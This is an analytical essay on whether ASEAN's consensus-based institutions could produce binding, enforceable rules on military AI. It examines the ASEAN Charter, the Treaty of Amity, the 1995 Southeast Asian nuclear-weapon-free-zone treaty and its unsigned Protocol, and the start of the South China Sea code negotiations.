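# ASEAN and military AI: can consensus diplomacy produce binding rules?

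## How ASEAN makes commitments and what "binding" means

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven member states with about 700 million people in total. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded it in 1967. Brunei, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia joined between 1984 and 1999, and Timor-Leste followed in October 2025, as Xinhua reported in *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). ASEAN has taken on trade, disaster relief, policing and much else, but its members have never pooled their defence, and it has no army or court.

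ASEAN's members have made both binding and non-binding commitments on weapons. In 1995 they signed a treaty that bars nuclear weapons from Southeast Asia, and it legally binds every state that has ratified it. In February 2025 their defence ministers adopted a joint statement on artificial intelligence in defence, which is not binding. Could ASEAN, given how it works, agree on binding rules for military AI and get its members to comply with them?

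Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, for anything from ordering spare parts to advising a commander to guiding a missile. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two categories overlap only partly, so a rule written for one can miss the other. Software that predicts when a helicopter's gearbox will fail is military AI but not a weapon. Ship-defence guns of the early 1980s could already fire on an incoming missile without anyone pressing a trigger, but they used radar and simple rules that few people would call AI.

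### Consensus, and what happens without it

The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, which ASEAN's leaders signed in November 2007, is the treaty that serves as its constitution. Article 20 begins by stating that decision-making "shall be based on consultation and consensus", but the Charter defines neither word. In practice, officials talk until they have a text that no government will oppose, without voting. A government that dislikes the text can let it pass by staying silent, but any government that objects can block it. Laos, with about eight million people, can block a decision as effectively as Indonesia, with more than 280 million.

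If member states cannot reach consensus, the question can go to the Summit, the meeting of heads of state or government, which "may decide how a specific decision can be made". The leaders could agree to put a blocked question to a vote or to let a smaller group go ahead, but Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter doesn't say how they would make that choice. Since consensus is the basic principle, the natural reading is that they need consensus to depart from it, so the government that blocked the original text could block the departure too. A bolder reading, which the text doesn't rule out, is that the leaders could depart from consensus over an objection, because consensus is only a "basic principle" and the Summit's power would mean little if any objector could cancel it. That would require leaders who were willing to overrule one of their own number.

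A serious breach of the Charter also goes to the Summit for decision. The Charter does not list penalties, provide for suspension or expulsion, or exclude the accused government from the decision. A member in breach therefore takes part in the consensus on how to respond, unless the others find a way around this.

The Charter contains one formula, "ASEAN Minus X" in Article 21, that lets members that are ready carry out a commitment while the rest join later. It covers only economic commitments, and members must first agree by consensus to use it. Seven governments that wanted to restrict autonomous weapons therefore could not use it to proceed without the other four.

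Those seven could still sign a treaty among themselves outside ASEAN. ASEAN could also adopt a treaty on military AI with its own voting rule, because the third paragraph of Article 20 preserves the decision rules in individual ASEAN treaties. Once in force, the treaty could run on that rule instead of on consensus. The members would have to accept the rule when they adopted the treaty, so each would have a veto then, but not at every later meeting.

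Changing the Charter itself is harder still. An amendment needs consensus among the foreign ministers, consensus among the leaders, and then ratification (formal approval under national law) by every member. ASEAN has amended the Charter only once, when the leaders adopted the *Cebu Protocol to Amend the Charter* (2026) on 8 May 2026. The protocol replaces the list of members in Article 4, the flag and the emblem, and leaves Article 20 unchanged. Timor-Leste had already joined by then. It deposited its instrument of accession on 25 October 2025, and the leaders signed the declaration admitting it the next day. Press reports nevertheless tied the protocol closely to its entry, and Bernama's *ASEAN Caps Cebu Summit With Unity Call Amid Global Uncertainty* (2026) described the protocol as a step toward the country's "eventual full membership". The protocol takes effect thirty days after the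 last of the eleven members ratifies it.

The habits around these rules, which diplomats call the "ASEAN Way", matter as much as the rules. In *Dispute Settlement the ASEAN Way*, the Singaporean lawyer Walter Woon (2012) identifies three: a wish to avoid losing face or making others lose it, a preference for consensus over confrontation, and a refusal to accept interference in a state's internal affairs without its consent. Article 2 of the Charter makes the last of these, non-interference, a legal principle. Woon also thinks outsiders underrate ASEAN because so much of its work happens out of public view. He may well be right, but the claim is hard to check because successful private diplomacy leaves no public record.

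The phrase about consent is the important part of Woon's third habit for military AI. Inspecting a neighbour's drone software would be interference by anyone's account unless the neighbour had consented to it, for example in a treaty. Non-interference makes governments reluctant to give that consent but does not rule it out.

### Who meets where

The Summit is ASEAN's highest body and generally meets twice a year. The foreign ministers, as the ASEAN Coordinating Council, prepare its meetings and coordinate how its agreements are carried out. Each policy field has its own ministers' meeting. ASEAN lists nine such bodies for political and security affairs in the January 2026 reprint of the Charter, including the foreign ministers, the commission that oversees the 1995 nuclear treaty, and the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM).

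The ADMM first met in 2006. The ADMM-Plus, which began in 2010, adds eight partners: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to the chair's statement of the Cebu summit (ASEAN, 2026), the ADMM-Plus has seven expert working groups, whose current cycle runs from 2024 to 2027. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue led by foreign ministers that began in 1994, is wider still, and its participants include the European Union and North Korea.

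The forum where a text is negotiated determines which governments can veto it. A text needs the agreement of eleven governments in the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) and nineteen in the ADMM-Plus. Those nineteen include the United States, China and Russia, whose armed forces would have the most to give up under any serious limit on military AI.

When ASEAN's defence ministers issue a statement instead of a treaty, they and their governments have chosen to do so. Article 10 of the Charter tasks ministerial bodies with implementing the Summit's agreements and sending recommendations to the Summit, but ASEAN's ministers also sign treaties. The law ministers' meeting produced an extradition treaty in November 2025, which the members must still ratify. Ministers signed an agreement on the digital economy on 14 November 2026, and the ASEAN Secretariat expects it to enter into force early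 in 2027.

One member chairs ASEAN each calendar year, in alphabetical order of the countries' English names. The Philippines chaired in 2026 and passed the post to Singapore for 2027, as Xinhua reported in *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). Thailand and then Timor-Leste come next, according to Thai PBS World's *Timor-Leste to chair ASEAN in 2029*. The chair runs the meetings, can push an initiative, speaks for ASEAN to outsiders, and can offer its "good offices", which means bringing two quarrelling governments together without judging between them. The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., did this in May 2026, when he met the prime ministers of Thailand and Cambodia after deadly fighting on their border. They agreed to keep talking and to extend the work of the ASEAN observers monitoring the ceasefire.

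The chair cannot make decisions alone, has no casting vote and cannot order a member to do anything. A determined chair can get military AI onto the agenda for twelve months, but the next chair may prefer another subject.

### The Treaty of Amity and its unused council

The *Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia* (1976), which ASEAN's five founders signed in Bali, is the closest thing ASEAN has to a general law on how states should behave towards each other. Its parties accept six principles, including non-interference, the peaceful settlement of disputes, and "renunciation of the threat or use of force". ASEAN (2026) counted 62 parties on 24 July 2026, in the chair's statement for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary. *Promoting Compliance*, a Cambridge University Press study of ASEAN's legal machinery, notes that they include China, India, Russia and the United States. One reason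 states outside the region join is that they must do so before they can take part in the East Asia Summit, the yearly meeting of ASEAN's leaders with those of the major powers.

The treaty's ban on force applies regardless of technology, so a party that sent a swarm of autonomous drones against a neighbour would break it just as surely as one that sent infantry. The difficulty is what would happen after the breach.

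The treaty provides for a High Council of ministers to deal with disputes. ASEAN set out the details a quarter of a century later in its *2001 Rules of Procedure of the High Council* (2001). Only a state directly involved in the dispute can start the procedure. It must give the other side fourteen days' notice, then write to the chair and to every party to the treaty. The chair then asks all the disputing states to confirm in writing that they accept the procedure, and without all of those letters the Council "may not proceed any further". If they arrive, the ministers meet within six weeks. Each Southeast Asian party has one representative, as does any outside party directly involved, and all of them must be present. They decide by consensus, with the disputing states taking part, and any decision takes the form of a recommendation.

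So the accused state can stop the case by declining to write a letter, staying away, or objecting to the result. It can also ignore the recommendation. Unsurprisingly, members had never called on the Council to mediate as of March 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *After 50 years, ASEAN's peace treaty needs new teeth* (2026). The strongest test came in 2025, when two parties to the treaty, Thailand and Cambodia, fought each other. Him's *In Search of Effective and Peaceful ASEAN Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* reports that Malaysia, then ASEAN chair, hosted ceasefire talks with the United States instead, and that China took part.

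Him, who directs a Cambodian research centre, sees an advantage in the High Council's fifty years of disuse, because governments can pick whichever peaceful method suits them, and a chair who telephones two prime ministers may achieve more than a council of ministers reading out claims. The Jakarta Post's writer likewise credits the treaty's record to its members' restraint more than to its procedures. Both points are fair, and both imply that the formal machinery itself does nothing. ASEAN also has procedures for trade disputes and for disputes over its other treaties, and *If You Build It They Still Will Not Come* (2014) found that no member had used any of them up to that time.

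Some Southeast Asian governments have accepted binding judgments from outside the region. Indonesia and Malaysia took a dispute over two islands to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, which ruled for Malaysia in 2002. Malaysia and Singapore took another island dispute there and received a ruling in 2008. The Treaty of Amity and the Charter both leave members free to use the court. Members have avoided being judged by fellow members, but a drafter could work around that by naming an outside arbitrator.

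### Binding, enforceable, effective

A commitment is binding when it creates a legal duty, which exists even if no one demands compliance. Between states, the usual form is a treaty that governments sign and then ratify, but a document's title matters less than whether the parties meant to create a legal duty. ASEAN's protocol on settling disputes under the Charter uses the term "ASEAN instrument" only for a written agreement that gives rise to members' "rights and obligations" under international law. The 2025 joint statement on AI creates no such obligations, so the protocol's dispute procedure does not cover it.

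A binding commitment is also enforceable if an agreed procedure can establish a breach and the breach then has a consequence. Parking rules are enforceable because a warden photographs the car, the fine is a fixed amount, and a driver who disagrees can appeal. A lease in a town with no courts is binding but not enforceable, because the tenant owes the rent but nothing happens if he doesn't pay.

An effective commitment changes what people do, whether or not it is binding or enforceable. People queue at a bus stop even though no law requires it and the only penalty for not queuing is disapproval. A speed limit on an empty road may be both binding and enforceable without slowing anyone down.

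Much confusion about ASEAN comes from treating "binding," "enforceable" and "effective" as the same thing. The Treaty of Amity is binding, but it is not enforceable in any useful sense, because the accused state can block the only procedure the treaty provides. It is unclear whether the treaty is effective. Members have mostly avoided war with each other, but the reasons could include the treaty, trade, or exhaustion after the conflicts of the 1960s and 1970s. People who defend ASEAN by citing this peace may be right about its effectiveness, even if critics who cite the missing penalties are right about enforceability.

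*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) argues that binding rules make a difference even without enforcement. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with proportionate measures of its own, such as suspending a concession. A government that has ratified a rule also can no longer defend its conduct purely by appeal to its interests; it has to argue about the text, the exceptions and the facts. These gains are real but smaller than people often hope for when they call for a binding treaty.

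### Legalization and five tests

Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, wanted to compare international agreements without sorting them into "law" and "not law". They defined a property called legalization, which has three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously specifies what those states must, may or must not do. Delegation is the degree to which the states have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it, and perhaps make further rules.

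Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was fairly precise and explicitly not binding. A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign saying "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 changes nothing.

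Their scheme deliberately leaves compliance out of the definition of legalization so that scholars can study whether legalization causes states to comply. A government deciding whether to spend years on a treaty needs to know more. Three adjustments turn the scheme into a set of questions for judging a regional commitment.

Obligation and precision become the first two tests, whether a commitment is law and whether it is precise. Delegation becomes two more, because it combines finding out what happened with doing something about it, and ASEAN has treated these separately. The third test is therefore who checks compliance, and the fourth is what follows a breach. Checking does not require a third party. Abbott and colleagues rate the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union low on delegation, yet the two governments monitored each other closely, with satellites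 and later with inspectors.

The fifth and last test, which has no counterpart in the scheme, is whether the states that matter most have accepted the text. Legalization is a property of a text, and a text can be highly legalized while the states whose conduct it was meant to change stay outside it. For military AI, the states that matter most are those that build, sell and field the systems in and around Southeast Asia, and several of them are not members of ASEAN.

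The Treaty of Amity shows how the tests work.

| Test | A strong answer | The 1976 Treaty of Amity |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | States have ratified a text that creates duties | Yes |
| Is it precise? | An outsider could tell a breach from compliance | Partly. The ban on force is fairly clear; "effective cooperation" could mean almost anything |
| Who checks? | A named body, or the other parties, with a right to information | Nobody |
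| What follows a breach? | A finding, then a cost that the parties fixed in advance | At most a recommendation, and only if the accused state agrees to the procedure |
| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Those with most to give up have joined | Yes, including China, India, Russia and the United States |

The treaty does well on the first and last tests but fails the middle two, on checking and consequences. These results may be connected. An outside power gives up little by joining when no one will inspect its compliance and no council can meet without its consent, and 62 states might not have joined a treaty with a working tribunal. The number of parties can't prove this, but the explanation fits a broader pattern. Abbott and Snidal (2000) observe in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer softer arrangements, with vaguer terms, lighter duties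 or weaker third parties, even when harder ones are available.

Weak commitments sometimes become stronger. Abbott and colleagues trace how governments protected the ozone layer, first with a vague convention in 1985, then with a precise protocol in 1987, and later with a procedure for dealing with states that fell behind on their obligations. This example gives some support to step-by-step diplomacy in Southeast Asia, but the 1985 convention was already a binding treaty, and ASEAN's defence ministers have started without one.

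## The 1995 treaty against nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia

ASEAN's governments also began with a non-binding statement on nuclear weapons, and they took twenty-four years to turn it into a treaty. The Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone (SEANWFZ, or the Bangkok Treaty) is the only treaty on a class of weapons that the region has produced itself. It gives its parties ways to deal with a violator, including a majority vote, that the Treaty of Amity lacks. None of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) has joined its Protocol, the annex written for them.

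### From a declaration to a treaty

ASEAN's five founders declared in Kuala Lumpur on 27 November 1971 that they would seek recognition of Southeast Asia as a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality, free from interference by outside powers. The United States was still fighting in Vietnam, and Britain was withdrawing most of its forces from Malaysia and Singapore. The declaration mentioned the trend towards nuclear-free zones elsewhere but did not commit its signatories to creating one.

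Members then disagreed for years about how far to go. Indonesia and Malaysia pushed for a nuclear-free zone. Thailand and the Philippines were allies of the United States, which had large bases in the Philippines and opposed the zone because it might hamper American ships and aircraft. ASEAN's leaders endorsed the aim at their 1987 summit, but serious drafting began only after the Cold War ended. American forces left their last Philippine base in November 1992. In July 1993, ASEAN's foreign ministers adopted a programme of action for the zone of peace, and on 15 December 1995 the leaders signed the treaty in Bangkok.

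This history gives some support to the view that a declaration can develop into law. But the departure of foreign forces removed the main obstacle, and ASEAN's drafting did not cause that departure.

ASEAN had only seven members when the treaty was signed in December 1995. The leaders of Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which had not yet joined, also signed, so the treaty covered all ten states of the region before ASEAN did. The drafters required only seven ratifications for the treaty to take effect, so no single signatory could block it. It reached that number in March 1997, although the Philippines did not ratify until 2001. ASEAN's Charter, by contrast, could not take effect until every member had ratified it.

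The treaty lists the ten states by name, so Timor-Leste needed an addendum as the legal basis for its accession. ASEAN's foreign ministers adopted one in May 2025, according to The Star's *Asean foreign ministers adopt draft addendum to facilitate Timor-Leste's membership into bloc* (2025). Timor-Leste became a party on 25 October 2025, and the treaty now binds all eleven ASEAN members. Tatoli's *Minister Bendito attends meeting of the SEANWFZ Commission* (2026) describes Timor-Leste's first meeting as a full party, in Manila on 20 July 2026.

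### What members gave up and what they kept

Article 3, the core of ASEAN's *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, bars parties from developing, making, acquiring, possessing, controlling, stationing, transporting, testing or using nuclear weapons. The bans apply to a party's conduct anywhere in the world, so a government could not keep a warhead in a friendly country outside the region.

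Each party also may not allow any other state to develop, possess, station, test or use nuclear weapons in its territory. This ban omits the word "transport", which appears in the ban on the parties' own conduct, so a Southeast Asian government has no duty to stop a foreign navy from carrying a nuclear weapon through its waters.

Under Article 7, each party, "on being notified", may decide for itself whether to let foreign ships and aircraft visit its ports and airfields or cross its airspace. Some passage does not need its permission, because the law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through territorial waters and wider rights through international straits and the main sea lanes of archipelagos. Article 2 preserves those rights.

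Under the treaty, a foreign submarine carrying nuclear missiles may pass through an Indonesian sea lane, and it may dock in a Southeast Asian port if the host agrees. The host may not let the submarine's navy build a warhead store on the quay. The treaty is less clear about cases in between. It defines "station" as to "deploy, emplace, implant, install, stockpile or store", but it does not set the number of days after which a visit becomes a deployment. A government that wanted to host a nuclear-armed ship for most of the year could argue that each port call was a visit.

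The drafters had good reason to leave decisions about port visits to each government. The United States normally neither confirms nor denies that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. When New Zealand refused a visit for that reason in 1985, Washington suspended its defence commitment to the country. Article 7 let each Southeast Asian government avoid asking whether a visiting ship carried nuclear weapons.

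The treaty's definition of a weapon covers nuclear explosives, but not a missile or bomber that can be separated from its warhead, or a nuclear-powered submarine with ordinary torpedoes. Civil nuclear energy remains lawful, but a party must have a programme's safety assessed before starting it, and must show the assessment to any other party on request, except for secret or commercial material. The parties also promise not to dump radioactive waste at sea within the zone.

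The treaty is difficult to leave. It runs indefinitely, and Article 22 provides for withdrawal only if another party commits an essential breach, with twelve months' notice. Parties also may not attach reservations, which are statements exempting a state from part of a treaty it accepts. The global Non-Proliferation Treaty is easier to leave because any state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

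The treaty's zone is unusually wide. It covers the land, territorial waters and airspace of the Southeast Asian states, as well as their continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and minerals. Much of the South China Sea lies within that distance of some Southeast Asian shore. The width makes little practical difference to the members, because their own bans apply everywhere and their duty to keep out foreign weapons applies only within their territory. But the Protocol would limit what the nuclear powers may do across the whole zone.

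### How the control system works

A Commission of all the parties' foreign ministers oversees compliance with the treaty. An Executive Committee of senior officials, one for each party, works under the Commission.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Each party must accept the agency's safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities within eighteen months. The signatories already had this obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the regional treaty added little on this point. Parties must also report any "significant event" in their territory that affects the treaty, and in practice the reporting government judges what is significant.

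The regional procedures apply when one government suspects another of a breach. If a party believes a neighbour is hiding a foreign warhead at an airfield, for example, it can ask the neighbour to explain, and the neighbour must supply the necessary information "without delay". The first government can also have the Executive Committee ask, to avoid a direct confrontation.

If the answer does not satisfy the suspicious government, it can request a fact-finding mission, stating the place, the reasons for its doubts and the treaty articles involved. The Executive Committee has three weeks to decide whether the request is in order and is not frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither country takes part in that decision. If the committee accepts the request, it immediately forwards it to the accused state and proposes a date for the mission no more than three weeks away. It also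 appoints three IAEA inspectors, none of them a national of either country. Inspectors could therefore arrive within about six weeks of the request.

The accused state "shall comply" and must give the inspectors prompt and unimpeded access to the suspected site. It may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. This exception is sensible, since no army would otherwise open an airbase, but the text does not specify who decides whether a locked room is related to the treaty.

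The inspectors report, and the Executive Committee then decides whether there has been a breach. A state in breach must correct it within a reasonable time and tell the committee how. If it fails or refuses, the foreign ministers meet as the Commission and choose "any measure" they think appropriate, which may include taking the matter to the IAEA or, if peace is in danger, to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The treaty does not list penalties.

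This procedure has a gap if a government refuses to admit the inspectors. The annex lets the accuser call for a meeting of the Commission, but it does not treat the refusal as proof of the suspected breach or prescribe a response by the ministers. The ministers would still have their general duty to ensure compliance and could reasonably hold that refusing access is itself a violation, but they would have to work that out during the crisis.

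Disputes over what the treaty means follow a different procedure. The governments involved negotiate or find a mediator. If they have not settled the dispute after a month, they may go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only if all of them consent. An accused government therefore has an incentive to present an awkward question of fact as a question of interpretation. Whether it could do so would depend on the Executive Committee.

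### Two-thirds can decide, but nobody seems to have asked them to

Article 8(8) is the most surprising clause for anyone who knows ASEAN, because it lets the Commission decide by two-thirds of those present and voting if it cannot reach consensus. Article 9 sets the same rule for the Executive Committee. With all eleven parties present and voting, eight votes are needed for a decision, so a government facing a finding of breach needs three allies to block it. Meetings can also proceed with only eight parties present, in which case six votes are enough.

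Ministers need consensus to amend the treaty, to adopt the Commission's rules of procedure and to call any review meeting after the first. But a two-thirds majority can overrule the rest on an accusation against a member. ASEAN's governments accepted this rule twelve years before they signed the Charter, which left it in place.

Southeast Asian governments have therefore accepted majority voting on a matter of security, though it is much less clear that they would ever hold such a vote. No public record shows a vote in either body, a request for a fact-finding mission, or a finding of breach. A request for clarification could have remained private, since the treaty requires a government to report it only to the Executive Committee.

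Myanmar came closest to testing the treaty. In June 2010 the Democratic Voice of Burma, an exile broadcaster, aired photographs and documents from a former army major who said that the military was trying to build nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who reviewed the material for the broadcaster, thought the equipment was crude but took the intention seriously. Myanmar's government denied the story. The treaty's fact-finding procedure was meant for specific allegations like this one, which concerned specific sites, but no mission is known to have gone.

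Myanmar's neighbours had defensible reasons not to send a mission. The evidence came from a single defector, the IAEA was itself questioning Myanmar, and in 2013 Myanmar signed an agreement that would give the agency's inspectors wider access. A regional mission might only have caused a quarrel. But if governments prefer to leave such suspicions to the IAEA, they may never use the region's own procedure. A majority rule can work without a vote, because a government that could lose one has reason to compromise, but only if it believes the others would vote.

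The treaty's Executive Committee met in Manila on 19 July 2026 to review a five-year action plan that runs to 2027, and the ministers met the next day (ASEAN, 2026). ASEAN said the ministers discussed the plan and closer links with other nuclear-weapon-free zones. Tatoli reported that Timor-Leste's minister stressed technical cooperation, training and the peaceful use of nuclear science. This work is useful, but it has little to do with detecting violations of the treaty.

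### Why the nuclear powers stayed out

The treaty binds Southeast Asian states, none of which has nuclear weapons. Its Protocol is open only to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. By joining it, each would promise to respect the treaty, not to contribute to any violation of it, and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any party to the treaty or anywhere within the zone.

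That last promise goes well beyond protecting Southeast Asians. If an American destroyer hunted a Chinese submarine 150 miles off the Philippine coast during a war, and both powers had ratified the Protocol, neither could use a nuclear weapon against the other there. Neither country is a party to the treaty, and ships of all countries may sail those waters. The text is also unclear about whether a submarine inside the zone may fire at a target thousands of miles outside it. American and Russian planners would have to allow for the possibility that launching a missile counts as using it. All five powers ratified the equivalent protocol for the Latin American zone, whose no-use pledge protects only the states in that zone.

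The treaty's area causes China a different problem, because China's claims in the South China Sea overlap the economic zones of several ASEAN members. Promising to respect a zone that includes those waters could look like a concession on those claims. The treaty eases this problem by drawing no map and stating that it does not prejudice rights under the law of the sea, but China still sought a separate understanding that the treaty would not affect its territorial position.

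The naval powers worried about ship transit, even though Articles 2 and 7 seem favorable to them. The word "deploy" could describe a submarine on patrol, and the Protocol would require outside powers to promise not to contribute to a host state's violation of the treaty. A navy could be accused of breaking the Protocol because a port visit had gone on too long.

The pledge not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties is unconditional. The nuclear powers usually want exceptions, for example if the protected state attacks them alongside a nuclear-armed ally or is building weapons of mass destruction. They regard such exceptions as part of deterrence, but ASEAN sees them as removing the protection just when a state might need it.

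ASEAN and the five nuclear powers talked for years without result. China said in 1999 that it was ready to sign but did not do so. Negotiations resumed in 2011, and that November ASEAN and all five powers announced that they had resolved their differences. The five were due to sign in Phnom Penh in July 2012, but shortly beforehand France, Russia and the United Kingdom put forward reservations. France's reportedly concerned self-defence, the United Kingdom's concerned future threats, and Russia's concerned the passage of ships and aircraft. ASEAN postponed the ceremony to study the reservations and never held it.

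ASEAN refused the nuclear powers' reservations to the Protocol, but it could probably have legally accepted some of them. Article 17 bans reservations to "this Treaty", whereas other articles refer to the treaty "and its Protocol" when they mean both, and the Protocol has no such ban. General treaty law then allows a state to attach a reservation unless it defeats the treaty's object and purpose. Even qualified signatures would have bound the five nuclear powers to respect the treaty, which is more than ASEAN has obtained since. However, ASEAN's members had accepted the treaty without exceptions, and a no-use pledge gives little protection if the user decides what counts as self-defence. The Russian reservation would probably have done the least harm, since the treaty already tolerates most transit. The reservations about self-defence and future threats would have undermined the no-use pledge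 itself.

### China's promise and the formula of May 2026

The question reopened in 2025, when Malaysia chaired ASEAN. On 8 July, its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, announced that China was willing to sign without reservation (Nor Afandi, 2025, *China Willing To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty Without Reservation*). He said "two to three" other nuclear-weapon states, which he did not name, had asked to resume earlier discussions. A few days earlier, he had said that Russia was also ready and that the United States was still reviewing the treaty. On 10 July, he said China would sign once the paperwork was complete (Bernama, 2025, *China Will Sign SEANWFZ Treaty As Soon As Documentation Is Ready*).

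ASEAN had not decided what to do about the other nuclear-armed states. A senior Malaysian official told reporters on 6 July that the treaty's bodies were still examining whether nuclear powers could attach reservations, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN conducts technical review relating to SEANWFZ protocol*. Indonesia's foreign minister, Sugiono, hoped that a Chinese signature would lead other nuclear-armed states to sign too, Antara reported.

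By the UN General Assembly that autumn, Mohamad was even more optimistic. He told journalists in New York that China's documents were progressing well and that other countries, "including the United States", had begun to express interest in signing without conditions, The Sun (2025) reported. These accounts of Russian and American intentions came from a Malaysian minister who had good reason to encourage countries that had not yet signed. Their interest may not lead to signature, or signature to ratification. The United States has signed the protocols for the South Pacific, African and Central Asian zones, but its Senate has approved none of them.

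The idea of letting the nuclear powers sign one at a time had already come up in July 2025, as the title of Newswav's *Individual nuclear weapon states invited to sign SEANWFZ* indicates. At their Cebu summit in May 2026, ASEAN's leaders set firm terms for it. They would keep talking to all five powers, "including those with reservations", but any power willing to sign and ratify without reservations could go ahead once it had given written "prior formal assurance" that it would do so.

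The written assurance guards against a repeat of 2012, when the objections arrived on the eve of the signing ceremony. Dropping the wait for all five powers also matches the Protocol, which has always entered into force separately for each power that ratifies it and never required a joint signing. ASEAN had chosen to hold one, which in effect let the most reluctant of the five delay the most willing.

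Having the nuclear powers sign the Protocol separately has drawbacks. If China signs first, it will get credit for restraint in a sea where it has disputes with several ASEAN members, and the United States may come to see the Protocol as a Chinese success that it does not want to complete. China's pledge would also cover only China's weapons. But a legally binding promise from the nearest nuclear power, covering waters where its ships confront those of ASEAN members, would be worth having even if no other nuclear power signed.

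No nuclear-weapon state had signed by July 2026. That month, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (2026), recorded that the Commission "reviewed progress on the discussions" about signing, and Timor-Leste's minister was still calling for all the nuclear-weapon states to sign early. The meeting between China's premier, Li Qiang, and ASEAN's leaders in Manila on 16 November was a natural occasion for China to sign, but the headline results in Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) were trade and cooperation on AI. By early December 2026, no government had announced a signature by any of the five nuclear-weapon states, sixteen months after Malaysia's foreign minister had described China's signature as a matter of documents.

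### The five tests, and the price of the promise

The treaty and its Protocol should be judged separately, because the negotiators could set rules for Southeast Asian governments but could not impose any on China or the United States.

| Test | The treaty, for ASEAN's eleven members | The Protocol, for the five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | Yes, without reservations | For none of them, since none has ratified |
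| Is it precise? | Mostly. Owning a warhead is a plain breach, but the line between a visit and stationing is blurred | Partly. It is unclear whether firing a missile out of the zone counts as use within it |
| Who checks? | The IAEA routinely, and three of its inspectors on a complaint | No body has a right to inspect |
| What follows a breach? | A finding by vote if necessary, a duty to correct it, then measures the ministers choose | A special meeting of the Commission |
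| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Yes, every state in the region | No |

As written, the treaty is enforceable against its members because an agreed procedure can establish a breach over the accused member's objection, and consequences follow, though the treaty does not fix them in advance. It is far stronger than the Treaty of Amity on checking and consequences, but far less successful at attracting outside powers. This contrast is consistent with the suspicion that outside powers join ASEAN's treaties when joining requires little of them. The Protocol does not subject outside powers to inspections, but its pledge not to use nuclear weapons would constrain their war plans.

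The Protocol also could not fully close the gap on the fifth test, because it is not open to four other states with nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a Norwegian People's Aid research project, estimated in March 2026 that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads and that the number available for use had risen for nine years in a row. China and India, the two nuclear powers nearest the zone, both enlarged their arsenals in 2025.

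ASEAN's governments accepted a control system in this treaty that they have refused almost everywhere else, mainly because they had little to lose. None of the ten signatories had nuclear weapons, and all had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nor did any of them base their defence on an ally's nuclear weapons. The Ban Monitor lists 33 "umbrella" states that do so at least in part, and the only four outside Europe are Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Thailand and the Philippines are not on the list, although both are allies of the United States. By 1995 the American bases had closed, and Article 7 protected the ship visits that some governments still valued.

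A government that expects never to be accused of a violation has little reason to resist majority votes and foreign inspectors. Members probably accepted the treaty's strict procedure because its ban required them to give up little. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that they would accept the same procedure for weapons they own or are buying, including military AI.

Giving up nuclear weapons was easy for Southeast Asian governments in 1995, but it may not stay easy. Indonesia's government talked openly in 1965 of building a bomb, and according to the Ban Monitor, discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea in 2025 and early 2026. A Southeast Asian government that wanted nuclear weapons would have to break or amend a treaty that it has no ordinary right to leave, and its neighbours could send inspectors without its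 vote.

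## The South China Sea: from the 2002 declaration to an unfinished code

ASEAN's 1971 declaration on a neutral Southeast Asia led to a nuclear treaty twenty-four years later. In November 2002, ASEAN and China adopted a declaration on the South China Sea and agreed to work towards a code of conduct. Twenty-four years later, they are still negotiating the code. Restraint requires governments to give up more here than it did in the nuclear case, because several Southeast Asian governments want the same reefs, fish and gas that China wants.

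### The dispute and the 2002 Declaration

China claims nearly all of the South China Sea and marks its claim on maps with a dashed line. Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines, Vietnam and Taiwan claim some of the same islands, reefs or waters. The line also cuts into the exclusive economic zone of Indonesia, which claims none of the disputed islands. The governments disagree about who owns the islands and reefs, most of them tiny, and who controls the fish, oil and gas around them. Much of the world's trade crosses this sea, and the US Navy sails there to contest claims that Washington considers excessive. The disputes have sometimes turned deadly. In 1988, dozens of Vietnamese military personnel died in a clash with Chinese forces over a reef, according to ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026).

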